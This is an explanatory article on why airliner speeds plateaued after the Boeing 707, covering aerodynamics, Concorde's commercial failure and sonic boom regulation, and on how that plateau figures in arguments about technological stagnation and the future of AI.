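# The halt in airliner speeds since the 1960s as a precedent for a plateau in AI

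## Why have airliners not become faster since the Boeing 707?

Airliners became faster for about four decades, until the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. Their cruise speed, the speed an aircraft holds for most of a flight, has hardly changed since. The case comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because AI performance has also risen steeply for years, and people disagree about whether a steep rise is evidence of how long it will last.

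Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period, so the absolute gains keep getting larger. An S-curve starts slowly, steepens and then levels off, and its early part is hard to tell from an exponential. A plateau is a long period in which a measure of performance stops improving. Airliner cruise speed has been on a plateau for more than sixty years.

### Cruise speeds and record speeds

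Some published cruise speeds are for normal cruise, which airlines choose for economy or range, and others are for maximum cruise, the fastest speed the aircraft can sustain regardless of fuel use. Boeing's catalogue of historic products lists a cruise of 300 mph and a top speed of 375 mph for the propeller-driven Stratocruiser, but it gives the 747 a "cruising speed" of 640 mph. Sound travels at about 1,060 km/h at the height where jets cruise, so 640 mph there would be Mach 0.97, or 0.97 times the local speed of sound, and no airline flies a 747 that fast. The figure is presumably a maximum for a lower altitude, where sound travels faster. For the DC-3 of 1935, Boeing lists 192 mph simply as "speed", although the aircraft cruised at about 160 mph in service.

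The long-range Boeing 707-320B had a maximum cruise of 525 knots (974 km/h) and a long-range cruise of 478 knots (885 km/h), according to GCC Ports' *Aircraft Technical Data*, which reprints entries from Gerard Frawley's directory of civil aircraft. For the 787-8, The Week's *Boeing 787-8 Dreamliner* (2025) gives a typical cruise of Mach 0.85, about 903 km/h, and British Airways' *Fleet facts* gives a maximum of 954 km/h.

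| Aircraft | First flight | Normal cruise (km/h) | Maximum cruise or top speed (km/h) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1935 | about 260 | 309 (kind of speed unclear) |
| Boeing Stratocruiser | 1947 | 483 | 604 |
| Boeing 707-320B | 1957 (first 707) | 885 | 974 |
| Boeing 747-100/-200 | 1969 | about 900 | 1,030 |
| Boeing 787-8 | 2009 | 903 | 954 |

Compared like for like, airliner speeds have barely changed in half a century: normal cruise went from 885 to 903 km/h and maximum speed from 974 to 954 km/h. In a popular version of the story, airliners have slowed down. Mark Drela, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, gave the usual numbers for this in 2009 in MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, with 525 knots for the 707 against 480 to 510 knots for the airliners of the day. But 525 knots is the 707-320B's maximum cruise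 speed. The smaller Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 do cruise more slowly, at around 830 km/h (450 knots), which is below even Drela's range.

From the DC-3 to the 707, normal cruising speed rose by about 5.7 percent a year. Had it kept rising at that rate, the 787 would have cruised at about 16,000 km/h. But much of the earlier rise came from a single change, the switch to jet engines. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Boeing 707* credits the arrival of jets with the largest single speed gain in the history of commercial flight, from 350 to 590 mph.

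Speed records are a separate series from airliner speeds, and military aircraft have set them since the Second World War. Ammous (2017), in *Slowdown*, dates the last absolute record for an air-breathing aircraft to 28 July 1976, when an SR-71, an American reconnaissance jet, reached 2,193 mph (3,530 km/h), a record that still stands. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020), a case study by a research group interested in how abruptly AI might advance, records rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956 and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The faster growth began with the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet whose single record added as much speed as 19 years of growth at the earlier rate. AI Impacts took its data from Wikipedia without checking them, but a transcription error is unlikely to explain an eightfold increase in the growth rate.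 In 1965, a chart of the records would have shown the steepest sustained growth so far, yet the last record came eleven years later.

Ammous also notes that passengers used to reach record speeds two or three decades after the military set them. On that pattern, passengers would have reached Mach 3 around 2000. But only Concorde, which cruised at Mach 2 from 1976 to 2003, carried paying passengers faster than sound for long.

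### Why jets settle near Mach 0.85

Air speeds up as it passes over the top of a wing, so some of it reaches the speed of sound while the aircraft is still flying well below it. If the aircraft flies a little faster, a pocket of supersonic air forms over the wing and ends in a shock wave. The shock wave takes energy out of the flow and can make it break away from the surface. This adds resistance, called wave drag. Jets cruise with a small amount of wave drag, but past a certain Mach number it rises so steeply that flying faster isn't worth the extra fuel.

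Designers can postpone this by sweeping the wing back, because the shock depends mainly on the part of the airflow that crosses the wing at right angles. Drela, in *Design Drivers of Energy-Efficient Transport Aircraft* (2011), gives the approximate relation

cos Λ ≈ M_crit / M

where Λ is the sweep angle, M the Mach number of the aircraft, and M_crit the Mach number that the wing section could tolerate without sweep, about 0.70 to 0.75 for modern sections. The 777, with a sweep of 31.6 degrees and a cruise of Mach 0.84, fits this with an M_crit of about 0.715. The same section at Mach 0.95 would need some 41 degrees. A wing with more sweep has to be longer, and so heavier, for the same span, and it gives less lift at take-off.

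High-bypass turbofans are also most efficient at lower speeds than the narrow engines of the 1960s, as Drela told the MIT School of Engineering. A jet engine makes thrust by throwing air backwards, and it wastes less energy moving a lot of air slowly than a little air fast. A high-bypass turbofan therefore has a large front fan that sends most of the air around the core, up to 93 percent of it in the newest designs of 2009. The large fan needs a large casing, which creates wave drag of its own at high speeds. Air has to enter the fan at about Mach 0.6 however fast the aircraft flies, so the surplus spills around the outside and speeds up. In Drela's example, the air over the casing moves at Mach 0.84 when the aircraft flies at Mach 0.72, and reaches Mach 1 when the aircraft flies at Mach 0.80.

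The Breguet range equation puts these effects together:

R = a × (M / TSFC) × (L / D) × ln(W₀ / W₁)

- R is the distance flown.
- a is the speed of sound at cruising height, about 295 metres per second, so a × M is the aircraft's speed.
- TSFC, thrust-specific fuel consumption, is the weight of fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust.
- L/D is the ratio of lift to drag.
- W₀ and W₁ are the aircraft's weights at the start and the end of the cruise, and ln is the natural logarithm.

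MIT OpenCourseWare's *Breguet Range Equation* derives an aircraft's range from the forces in level flight. Lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so the thrust required is the weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio (L/D), which is typically 15 to 20 for modern aircraft. Fuel flow is proportional to thrust, and the aircraft needs less thrust as it burns fuel and gets lighter. Adding up the distance flown as the weight falls gives the logarithm in the range equation.

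Flying faster raises both M and TSFC in the equation. Drela's rule of thumb is that TSFC grows as M to the power 0.7 for an engine optimised for its cruise speed, so range grows only as M to the power 0.3 if L/D is unchanged. Going from Mach 0.80 to 0.90 then adds 3.6 percent to the distance flown on the same fuel, compared with 12.5 percent if TSFC stayed constant. If L/D starts at 17, a fall to 16.4 cancels that gain. If wave drag lowers it to 15, a flight of 3,000 nautical miles needs about 10 percent more fuel than at Mach 0.80, even without counting the heavier wing.

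Airlines could save fuel by flying more slowly in aircraft designed for lower speeds. When Drela used a computer model to redesign a 737-class aircraft from scratch for each speed, fuel burn kept falling as cruise speed dropped below Mach 0.80. (Slowing the existing aircraft without redesigning it raised fuel burn, because its wing and engines suited the higher speed.) But a slower aircraft makes fewer trips, and passengers on long routes dislike the extra travel time. Cruising at Mach 0.80 to 0.85 is a compromise between saving fuel and saving time, since wave drag sharply increases fuel burn at higher speeds.

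### Seventeen minutes

A flight of 3,000 nautical miles, roughly the width of the Atlantic, takes 5 hours 43 minutes at a steady 525 knots. At 500 knots it takes 6 hours, which is 17 minutes longer.

The fuel saved by flying slower is harder to estimate. *The Speed of Commercial Jets* (2017), a blog post, uses the rule that drag grows with the square of speed, so that flying 10 percent faster takes 21 percent more fuel. By that rule, slowing from 525 to 500 knots saves about 9 percent. This crude rule leaves out wave drag, which would make the saving larger, and the drag from producing lift, which shrinks as speed rises and would make the saving smaller. Boeing compared two designs in 2002, and Norris, an aviation journalist, reported that the one for normal speeds would burn about 10 percent less fuel than the one for Mach 0.96 to 0.98. Scaling that saving down to a 25-knot difference gives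 a second estimate of about 4 percent.

With Drela's typical values, an L/D of 17 and a TSFC of 0.5 per hour, the Breguet equation gives about 19 tonnes of fuel for the six-hour trip in an aircraft that weighs 100 tonnes without fuel and carries 200 people. The slower speed therefore saves between 0.8 and 1.8 tonnes, or 4 to 9 kilograms per passenger, and adds 17 minutes to the trip. Few people would notice the extra time, but the fuel savings matter to an airline that repeats the trip every day for twenty years.

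### The Sonic Cruiser

In March 2001 Boeing unveiled the Sonic Cruiser, an airliner that would fly just below the speed of sound and cut journey times by 15 to 20 percent. Airlines liked it at first. According to a case history from Stanford University, Boeing asked airline executives to choose between this aircraft and a larger 747, and they chose the Sonic Cruiser. The programme's manager promised to cut five hours from a round trip between London and Singapore. Boeing said the fuel penalty would be small, but its rival Airbus put it at 40 percent.

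While developing the Sonic Cruiser, Boeing's engineers kept a second design for comparison, with the same advanced materials and systems but a conventional shape and speed. The comparison is unusually informative because the two designs differed mainly in what they used the new technology for. The Seattle Times' *Boeing to scrap Sonic Cruiser in shift from faster to cheaper* (2002) describes the choice as one between trips 15 to 20 percent shorter at roughly the operating cost of a 767 and trips of the usual length at 15 to 20 percent lower operating cost. According to Norris, no airline at a meeting in October 2002 rated the higher cruise speed highly. Boeing dropped the Sonic Cruiser that December and developed the conventional design into the 787.

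The test is weaker evidence because it came after the attacks of September 2001, when fewer people were flying. Airlines lost $13 billion in 2001 and $11.3 billion in 2002. Business travellers, who were expected to pay extra for speed, were staying at home or buying cheap tickets. Flight International blamed the aftermath of the attacks for the airlines' switch from speed to cost, and the same vote might have gone the other way in 2000. But airlines kept buying the slower aircraft after they recovered. The 787 reached a thousand orders in 2013, in less time than any earlier wide-body airliner.

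### What improved instead

The 1950s jets needed range above all. When fuel became expensive in the 1970s, manufacturers concentrated on reducing fuel use. *The Future of Aviation* (Lesiv and Maini, 2023), an essay for an investment firm, cites International Council on Clean Transportation figures showing that the average fuel burn of new jets has halved since 1960. Boeing says its 757 was up to 80 percent more fuel efficient than the 727 it replaced, which means about 44 percent less fuel for the same work. It lists a slower cruise speed for the 757, 500 mph against the 727's 570. Boeing's *787 Dreamliner in flight* claims that the 787 uses 20 to 25 percent less fuel than the aircraft it replaces. According to Norris, the design that became the 787 would use 17 to 20 percent less fuel per passenger than a 767-300. Range also roughly doubled, from 6,920 km for a full 707-320B to 13,620 km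 for a 787-8.

A chart of airliner speed leaves out fares, safety and passenger numbers. Fares fell by about half over forty years, according to *The Speed of Commercial Jets*, though the post attributes most of the drop to deregulation, the end of government control over American fares and routes. Better engines can explain only part of it. Lesiv and Maini put the chance of an airline accident at about one in a million, and count nearly three million passengers a day at American airports, or close to a billion a year.

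Scheduled journey times have increased. Ammous compared the ten busiest American routes in 2017 with the oldest timetables he could find, from 1969 to 1972. Every route took longer in both directions in 2017, by 18 percent on average. He attributes this to crowded airports, where aircraft queue to take off and to reach the gate, and to pilots flying at economical speeds.

His table helps separate the two causes, because slower cruising should add time in proportion to distance and queues should not. Scheduled flight times grew by an average of 16 minutes on the four shortest routes, where flights used to take about 70 minutes, and by 22 minutes on the three longest, where they took more than four hours. The three routes in between, all to or from New York, gained 23 minutes on flights of about two hours. Slower cruising may explain a few of the extra minutes on the long routes, but most of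 the rest looks like time spent waiting at airports.

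## Why did Concorde fail commercially?

Concorde flew from London to New York in about half the usual time, saving far more time than an airliner can by flying a little closer to Mach 1. Britain and France jointly developed it as a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner designed to cruise faster than sound. Only 14 entered service, all with the two countries' state airlines.

### Why the industry expected supersonic airliners

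In the late 1950s, supersonic airliners looked like the obvious next step. A crewed aircraft first passed Mach 1 in level flight in 1947, and the American B-58 bomber, which could reach Mach 2, first flew in November 1956. That same month, a British committee began to study whether airliners could also fly faster than sound. It reported in 1959 that they could, and recommended one aircraft for the Atlantic at Mach 1.8 and a smaller one at Mach 1.2. The committee estimated a market of 150 to 500 aircraft. It accepted that supersonic travel would cost more at first, but expected better technology to gradually eliminate the difference.

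The engineers settled on a speed of about Mach 2 because of heat. An aircraft's skin gets hotter the faster it flies, and at Mach 2 the tip of Concorde's nose reached 127°C, according to a retrospective in the aviation magazine AIN (2003). Repeated exposure to higher temperatures weakens aluminium, and manufacturers had little experience of building with titanium or steel.

Britain and France signed a treaty in November 1962 to build Concorde together. It had no exit clause, which according to AIN was at Britain's insistence, because the British expected the French to pull out. Two years later a new British government wanted to cancel the project but found that France could sue in the International Court of Justice, which would probably make Britain pay half the development costs anyway. The project therefore survived long after British ministers had stopped expecting it to make money.

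Boeing, too, expected passengers to move to supersonic aircraft. Ammous writes that it gave the 747 an upper deck because it assumed the aircraft would end up carrying cargo. Instead, the 747 became the most popular long-haul airliner of its time and Concorde's main competitor.

### What Mach 2 cost

A thin aircraft with narrow wings flies best above Mach 1, but it gets little lift at take-off and landing speeds. Concorde had a slender triangular wing, so at low speed it had to fly with its nose high and its engines near full power. Supersonic flight also moves the point where the lift acts much further back. Between take-off and cruise, this point shifts about eight inches on a 747, but it shifted seven feet on Concorde. To keep the aircraft balanced, the flight engineer pumped 12 tons of fuel into the tail, where it was unusable until the aircraft slowed down.

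Those 12 tons were about equal to Concorde's entire payload. AIN puts the payload at 6 percent of the maximum take-off weight, compared with about 20 percent for a 747. Concorde's maximum was 400,000 pounds (181 tonnes), so 6 percent is 24,000 pounds, or 12 American tons. If the structure or the fuel load had grown by one percent of the take-off weight, Concorde would have lost a sixth of its payload, while a 747 would have lost a twentieth. With 2 percent less range, Concorde could not have crossed the Atlantic.

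Concorde burned four times as much fuel per passenger as a 747, using the same amount to take 100 people across the Atlantic as a 747 used to take 400. Other estimates range from five to seven times as much. These may compare Concorde with newer aircraft, since subsonic airliners continued to improve while Concorde kept its 1960s engines. Even by the lowest estimate, any rise in fuel prices added four times as much to the cost of a Concorde seat as to the cost of a 747 seat. The oil shock of 1973 came less than three years before Concorde's first passenger flight.

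Development costs also rose far beyond the plan. The two governments first expected to spend £150 million to £170 million, and by 1973 the cost had grown about fivefold. Flight International put the total from 1962 to 1976 at £1.2 billion, or seven to eight times the first estimate, excluding the cost of building the production aircraft. Part of the increase came from inflation and part from repeated redesigns as the aircraft grew heavier. Sharing the work equally also raised costs, because each country wanted its own production line.

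Concorde's development cost of £1.2 billion comes to about $174 million for each of the 14 aircraft that entered service, at the exchange rate of early 1976. That is nearly three times the $60 million it cost to build one. If 200 aircraft had been sold, the development cost would have been about $12 million each. Concorde needed large sales to pay for its development, but it was hard to sell because it cost about twice as much as a 747 to buy and to operate and had a quarter of the seats.

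Speed could have made up for part of this, since an aircraft that crosses the ocean in half the time can make more trips in a day. But British Airways flew its Concordes for an average of only 2.6 hours a day, instead of the planned 7.5, so each hour in the air had to cover almost three times its planned share of the fixed costs. In the first five years, both airlines lost money on Concorde nearly every year, even without counting the price of the aircraft. AIN reports that the British government sold British Airways its seven Concordes for one pound each.

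### Booms over St. Louis and Oklahoma City

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves, which merge on the way down and reach the ground as a sonic boom that sounds like a crack or a clap of thunder. The boom continues for as long as the aircraft stays above Mach 1, so everyone along the route hears it.

American officials tested how well people would tolerate sonic booms. In St. Louis in the early 1960s, 90 percent of the residents interviewed said that the booms interfered with their lives in some way, and 35 percent found them annoying. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) recounts that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, then arranged 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months of 1964. About 27 percent of residents said they could not accept repeated booms. Most people could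 apparently live with them, but a single flight across the United States would pass over millions of people, and officials would face many angry voters if a quarter of them objected. One B-58 flight that set a speed record between New York and Los Angeles brought more than 10,000 complaints.

The FAA banned civil flight above Mach 1 over the United States in 1973. The agency's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) says that researchers could not identify a level of sonic boom that the public would accept, so the agency had no basis for a noise limit and limited speed instead. The ban confined Concorde's supersonic flying to the ocean.

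Concorde was also loud at airports. It took off with afterburners, which inject fuel into the exhaust for extra thrust. New York kept it out until a court ruling in 1977. The manufacturers spent millions trying to make the engines quieter, but found that effective silencers would use too much fuel.

### The Boeing 2707 and the Tupolev Tu-144

President Kennedy announced plans for an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, the day after the airline Pan Am said it had reserved six Concordes. The government chose Boeing's design, the 2707, at the end of 1966. Its wings would swing out for take-off and fold back for supersonic flight, but the design became too heavy to cross the Atlantic, and in 1968 Boeing switched to a fixed wing.

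In late 1969 the Department of Transportation asked for engines 12 decibels quieter, which meant a heavier engine and a larger wing. By then Boeing expected the 2707 to weigh 100,000 pounds more than a 747, carry two-thirds as many passengers and cost twice as much. It told the department that it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production, and the noise standard was part of the reason the project had become unviable. Congress ended the funding in 1971, after a campaign by environmental groups and more than $800 million of spending.

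The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. Concorde could cruise at Mach 2 without afterburners, but the Tu-144 had to keep its afterburners on, and its early version could fly only about 2,600 km. Ammous counts 55 commercial flights and attributes the end of the service to safety concerns. A director of the Soviet airline Aeroflot later said that the aircraft had become too expensive to run. High fuel use was a serious problem for the Tu-144 even though the American ban didn't apply there and its designers had at first been free to ignore operating costs.

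### How British Airways made a profit

British Airways eventually made an operating profit on Concorde by dropping all its scheduled routes except London to New York, raising fares, cutting overheads and selling charter trips. By 2003 a return ticket across the Atlantic cost about $12,000. But taxpayers had paid for the aircraft, and the profit would not have covered the cost of new ones, let alone their development.

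On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed shortly after taking off from Paris. Both airlines grounded their aircraft for 16 months to modify the fuel tanks, tyres and wiring. They resumed service in late 2001, just after the September 11 attacks, when demand for expensive flights had collapsed. Neither airline made money on Concorde after that.

The manufacturer then estimated that future maintenance would cost over $60 million more than the airlines had expected. Air France stopped flying Concorde in May 2003, which would have left British Airways to pay for nearly all of the support. British Airways had planned to keep flying it until at least 2010, but stopped in October 2003. The crash and the maintenance bill explain the timing of Concorde's retirement, but the governments had already given up trying to sell it in 1979.

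### Was it cost or government?

Ammous doubts that Concorde failed for economic reasons. In his view, rich and busy people would have paid thousands of dollars to save four hours, and competing manufacturers would have brought the price down as they improved the technology. State-backed companies built Concorde and sold it only to state airlines, so politics decided its future. Campaigns against noise then closed the land routes. As evidence, he notes that the manufacturers never filled more than 100 orders, and that the two governments refused when Virgin, a private airline, offered to buy the whole fleet in 2003.

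The orders are weaker evidence of demand than they look, because most were options, which reserved a place in the queue but let the airline withdraw later. Nearly every airline did. Ammous also counts 122 orders for the Boeing 2707, which never reached a finished prototype. In the 1960s, an option was a cheap precaution for an airline that feared its rivals would get supersonic aircraft first. AIN points out that airlines had just spent heavily on jets that made their young propeller fleets obsolete, and could not afford to do the same again.

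Virgin's offer is better evidence of demand, but only for second-hand aircraft whose development no longer had to be paid for. The refusal of that offer may have ended Concorde early. Still, a private owner would have needed far less demand to run seven or fourteen old aircraft than to pay for new ones.

State direction helps explain why Concorde was built, but it is a weaker explanation for why it failed. Boeing paid for the 747 itself but objected to contributing even a quarter of the cost of its supersonic 2707, which was later cancelled and would probably never have been started without government money. Airlines also chose the future 787 over Boeing's faster Sonic Cruiser, even though the Sonic Cruiser was a private project and no sonic boom ban applied to it. This suggests that a faster airliner can fail commercially without state direction. Ammous contrasts aviation with the less centralised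 car industry, where speed records keep rising, but record-breaking cars are poor evidence of how fast people drive.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it oversimplified to blame regulation for Concorde's failure, and the sales figures mostly support them. By the end of the 1960s it was fairly clear that Concorde would not be allowed to fly supersonically over land, but its British manufacturer still forecast sales of 200 to 250. The ban can't explain the fall from that forecast to 14. Higher fuel prices and cheap seats on the 747 are more likely causes.

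Regulation did matter, but its effect is hard to separate from cost. A ban on supersonic flight over land shrinks the market, so each aircraft has to carry more of the development cost. Airport noise limits make the engines heavier or less fuel-efficient. In the 1990s NASA and American manufacturers designed a 300-seat, Mach 2.4 airliner around the overland ban, planning to fly it supersonically only over water. They still gave up in 1999, partly because airport noise limits were tightening faster than engines were getting quieter, and partly because a seat would have cost too much.

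### A noise limit in place of a speed limit

The United States may soon lift the ban. On 30 June 2026 the FAA proposed to let civil aircraft fly faster than sound over land if the boom raises the air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot (psf). According to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *FAA拟解禁超音速客机* (2026), Concorde's boom at Mach 2 measured 1.94 psf, which is nearly 18 times the proposed limit.

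An ordinary supersonic aircraft can meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, so the lower part of a descending shock wave moves ahead of the upper part and the wave bends upwards. If the aircraft flies only slightly faster than sound, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground, and people below hear at most a faint rumble. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, demonstrated this in February 2025 with a small test jet, the XB-1.

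Mach cutoff works only at modest speeds. In still air, the aircraft has to fly slower than the speed of sound at ground level, which is about 1,225 km/h on a mild day, or about Mach 1.15 at cruising height. At that speed, a 4,000 km flight across the United States would take 3 hours 16 minutes, against 4 hours 26 minutes at the 787's normal cruise. The 70-minute saving would be noticeable to passengers, but wave drag is severe at that speed. Boom's planned airliner, the Overture, is meant to cruise at Mach 1.7, which the proposal would allow only over water.

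NASA is working on quiet flight at higher speeds with the X-59, an experimental jet shaped to keep its shock waves from merging, so that people on the ground should hear a soft thump. Rowe (2026), in *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*, reported in June that NASA was testing the jet. The FAA wants more research before it relies on this method, and its proposal would still forbid any thump above 0.11 psf. International regulators don't expect to finish a standard for low-boom aircraft before 2031.

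The proposal also has critics on the other side. AeroCorner's *The FAA’s Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* (2026) reports that the environmental groups Earthjustice and the Sierra Club asked the FAA in August to drop it, and that specialists in aircraft noise object that pressure is a poor measure of how loud or annoying a boom is. The FAA aims to finish the rule by mid-2027, and the 1973 ban applies until then. The FAA must also set noise limits for take-off and landing, and it doesn't expect a manufacturer to apply for approval of a new supersonic design because of the first rule alone.

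Boom's progress has been slow. Fortune (2021) reported that the company planned to fly the Overture in 2026 and carry passengers by 2029. *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that Boom first ran the core of a prototype engine in November 2026. Boom plans to use the same core in gas turbines that it will sell to data centres. United Airlines has agreed to buy 15 Overtures, but only if they meet its requirements, much as airlines once reserved Concordes. In October, United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said of the 2029 target, "It's not going to happen in '29" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

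If airlines bought many supersonic aircraft soon after the overland ban ended, that would be good evidence that regulation had held speeds down. Weak sales would be harder to interpret, because the new rule would allow only about Mach 1.15 over land. Ocean routes are a better test, because supersonic flight over them has always been legal, and no company has put another supersonic airliner on them in the fifty years since Concorde entered service.

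Business jets may respond differently, because their owners care less about the cost of a seat. Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, told Fortune that a supersonic private jet would not be viable without overland flight. He pointed to Aerion, a start-up that had closed the month before for lack of funding. If supersonic business jets sell after the ban ends and supersonic airliners don't, then probably the ban held back the business jets and cost held back the airliners.

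## How is the halt in flight speeds used in arguments about stagnation and AI?

Some writers on economic growth treat the halt in airliner speeds as a sign that technological progress in rich countries slowed from about 1970. The economist Tyler Cowen named this thesis in his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*. AI sceptics have since used the halt to argue that progress in computing could stop too.

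### Growth that can happen only once

*Is US economic growth over?* (Gordon, 2012) describes innovation as a series of separate inventions, each followed by smaller improvements that use up its potential. Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that many of these gains can happen only once. In 1885 the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying water, and indoor plumbing could abolish that chore only once. His best illustration is transport speed. Until 1830 people and goods moved no faster than a horse or a sailing ship. Speeds then rose until the Boeing 707 arrived in 1958, and they have not risen since.

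If the largest gains were of this kind, growth should slow as they run out. American output per person doubled in the 28 years after 1929 and again in the next 31. Gordon sketched a future in which the next doubling takes from 2007 to 2100, though he called it a "provocative fantasy". The slowdown so far is better documented. Jason Crawford, in his newsletter Roots of Progress, cites later figures from Gordon, in which output per hour grew by 2.82 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the first rate and in 43 at the second.

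Speed fits Gordon's idea less well than indoor temperature, another of his examples. Once a room is comfortable, nobody wants it warmer, but passengers would still like shorter flights. Faster flights cost too much, and a cheap way to fly at Mach 2 would restart the trend in speed.

The technology investor Peter Thiel uses the same example but blames culture. Thiel (2011), in *The End of the Future*, calls travel speed the "most literal instance of non-acceleration". He writes that ships, trains, cars and aircraft got faster for centuries, until Concorde's retirement in 2003 reversed the trend. In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026), he says he leans towards the view that people became averse to risk and science became bureaucratic and regulated.

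The history of airliners supports Gordon more than Thiel. Airlines turned down the Sonic Cruiser because the alternative was cheaper to run, and Britain and France spent more than a billion pounds on Concorde before they stopped trying to sell it, so neither case looks like timidity. The American ban on supersonic flight over land fits Thiel's account better, but some people overstate its effect. *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, includes an estimate that aircraft would now fly at 2,500 mph if progress had continued at its pace before the ban. The ban never applied to air forces, yet even the SR-71's record is slower than that.

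### The 707 and the 737 MAX

Thiel returned to aircraft in 2020, in a review of Ross Douthat's book *The Decadent Society*. He compared the 707, cruising at 977 km/h, with Boeing's latest aircraft, the 737 MAX, cruising 14 percent slower at 839 km/h. But the 737 MAX mainly flies shorter routes, on which extra speed saves only a few minutes. The 787 is a better match, because it flies the long routes that the 707 once did. Thiel also compared a near-maximum cruise speed for the 707 with a normal cruise speed for the 737 MAX.

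| Comparison | 707 (km/h) | Later aircraft (km/h) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thiel's: 707 maximum, 737 MAX normal | 977 | 839 | −14% |
| 707 maximum, 787 normal | 977 | 903 | −8% |
| Both maximum, 787 | 974 | 954 | −2% |
| Both normal, 787 | 885 | 903 | +2% |

Using the 787 removes 64 km/h of Thiel's 138 km/h gap, and comparing both aircraft at normal cruise speed removes the rest. Thiel is still right that passengers are hardly moving any faster. Gordon's stronger claim, that aircraft fly slower now than in 1958, doesn't hold for long-haul flights.

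### Is speed a good measure of progress in aviation?

Rosenberg and Thompson, in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, measure an aircraft's productivity by multiplying its speed by its number of seats. A 747 carrying 400 people at 900 km/h delivers 360,000 passenger-kilometres an hour, while Concorde, carrying 100 people at about 2,120 km/h, delivered 212,000. The slower 747 was 70 percent more productive by this measure, even before counting fuel. Rosenberg and Thompson also found that operating cost per passenger-mile fell with each successive aircraft.

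Their measure matters more to airlines than to passengers in a hurry, since 300 more seats don't shorten anyone's journey. But the extra seats do make tickets cheaper, and far more people have wanted cheap tickets than fast flights.

A broader reply is that aviation is a poor guide to technology as a whole. Nintil's *No great technological stagnation* (2016), a blog post, collects published measurements for dozens of technologies, from coal boilers to solar cells. It acknowledges that aircraft speed has stagnated, but its charts show aircraft becoming more fuel-efficient, and most of the trends don't bend around 1970. Its author wrote in the comments that the post doesn't debunk Gordon or Cowen, because individual technologies can improve steadily while the economy's productivity slows. The charts can't show whether fewer wholly new technologies are appearing, since a new technology has no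 past measurements to plot.

*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) argues that small improvements often add up to a transformation. The halving of jets' fuel burn since 1960 is a fair example. Crawford was at first sceptical about stagnation, but came to think that such gains don't close the gap with earlier progress. He compares the fifty years to 2025, which had a revolution in information technology, to the fifty years to 1925, which had the telephone and radio but also electric power, the internal combustion engine, synthetic materials and the germ theory of disease.

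A later post, Nintil's *The Great Stagnation*, argues against expecting a trend to continue just because it has lasted a long time. It imagines a chip company in the year 10000 whose boss is furious that transistors have stopped shrinking, although physics forbids smaller ones. Wave drag is a less absolute limit, but it makes a similar complaint about airliner speeds look odd too.

### Does AI end the stagnation?

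When his book came out, Cowen expected the stagnation to last at most two more decades, as Crawford notes in Roots of Progress. By 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten, Cowen had provisionally declared that it was ending, because of advances in AI, solar power, space and biotechnology. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* that Cowen expects AI to raise American growth only from 2 to 2.5 percent a year, so the economy would double in 28 years instead of 35. He dismisses Silicon Valley forecasts of 20 or 40 percent, because government, health care, universities and non-profits make up 40 to 50 percent of the economy and will adapt slowly. He still expects nearly everyone's job to change radically.

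Thiel is less ready to say the stagnation is over, although he was an early investor in OpenAI. He speaks of an "AI revolution", but he told The Harvard Salient that "technology" has come to mean computing because little else is progressing. He still offers aircraft speed as one measure of progress, along with cancer cures and income per person. By those measures, even very capable AI would leave much of the stagnation in place until it improved something outside computing.

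### From airliners to processors

In an earlier interview with Cowen, Thiel said there had been plenty of innovation in "the world of bits" but not much in "the world of atoms", and named supersonic travel first among the things that had stalled. He contrasts aircraft with computing, whereas AI sceptics treat aircraft as a preview of what will happen to computing. Gordon fits neither group well, since he wrote in 2012 that computing's main effect on productivity had already faded. The two arguments also depend on different explanations of why aircraft stopped getting faster. If the causes were timidity and regulation, computing could escape by avoiding them, but if each gain in speed cost more and was worth less than the one before, computing could run into the same problem.

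Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer, took the second view in a talk to designers, Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014). He imagined a Boeing engineer in 1965 who had seen airliners go from 170 km/h in the 1920s to nearly 1,000, and who naturally expected routine supersonic travel by 2014. Cegłowski gave three reasons why it never came:

- **Diminishing returns.** Faster aircraft needed exotic materials and vast amounts of fuel.
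- **Unexpected harms.** Sonic booms disturbed people on the ground, and supersonic exhaust damaged the ozone layer.
- **Good enough.** Very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six.

He saw all three in computing. Chip factories were getting more expensive, putting everything online caused social harm, and most people's devices already did what they needed. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like that of 2014.

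His best evidence was the clock speed of processors, the number of cycles a chip completes each second. Clock speeds rose quickly until about 2005. Cegłowski says Intel was working on a 7 GHz chip at the time, but it gave off 150 watts of heat. A chip's power use grows with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to speed, doubling the speed takes eight times the power. For decades manufacturers avoided this by making transistors smaller, which let them lower the voltage. By the mid-2000s they couldn't lower it much further without transistors leaking too much current, so Intel began putting several processors, called cores, on each chip instead of making one run faster.

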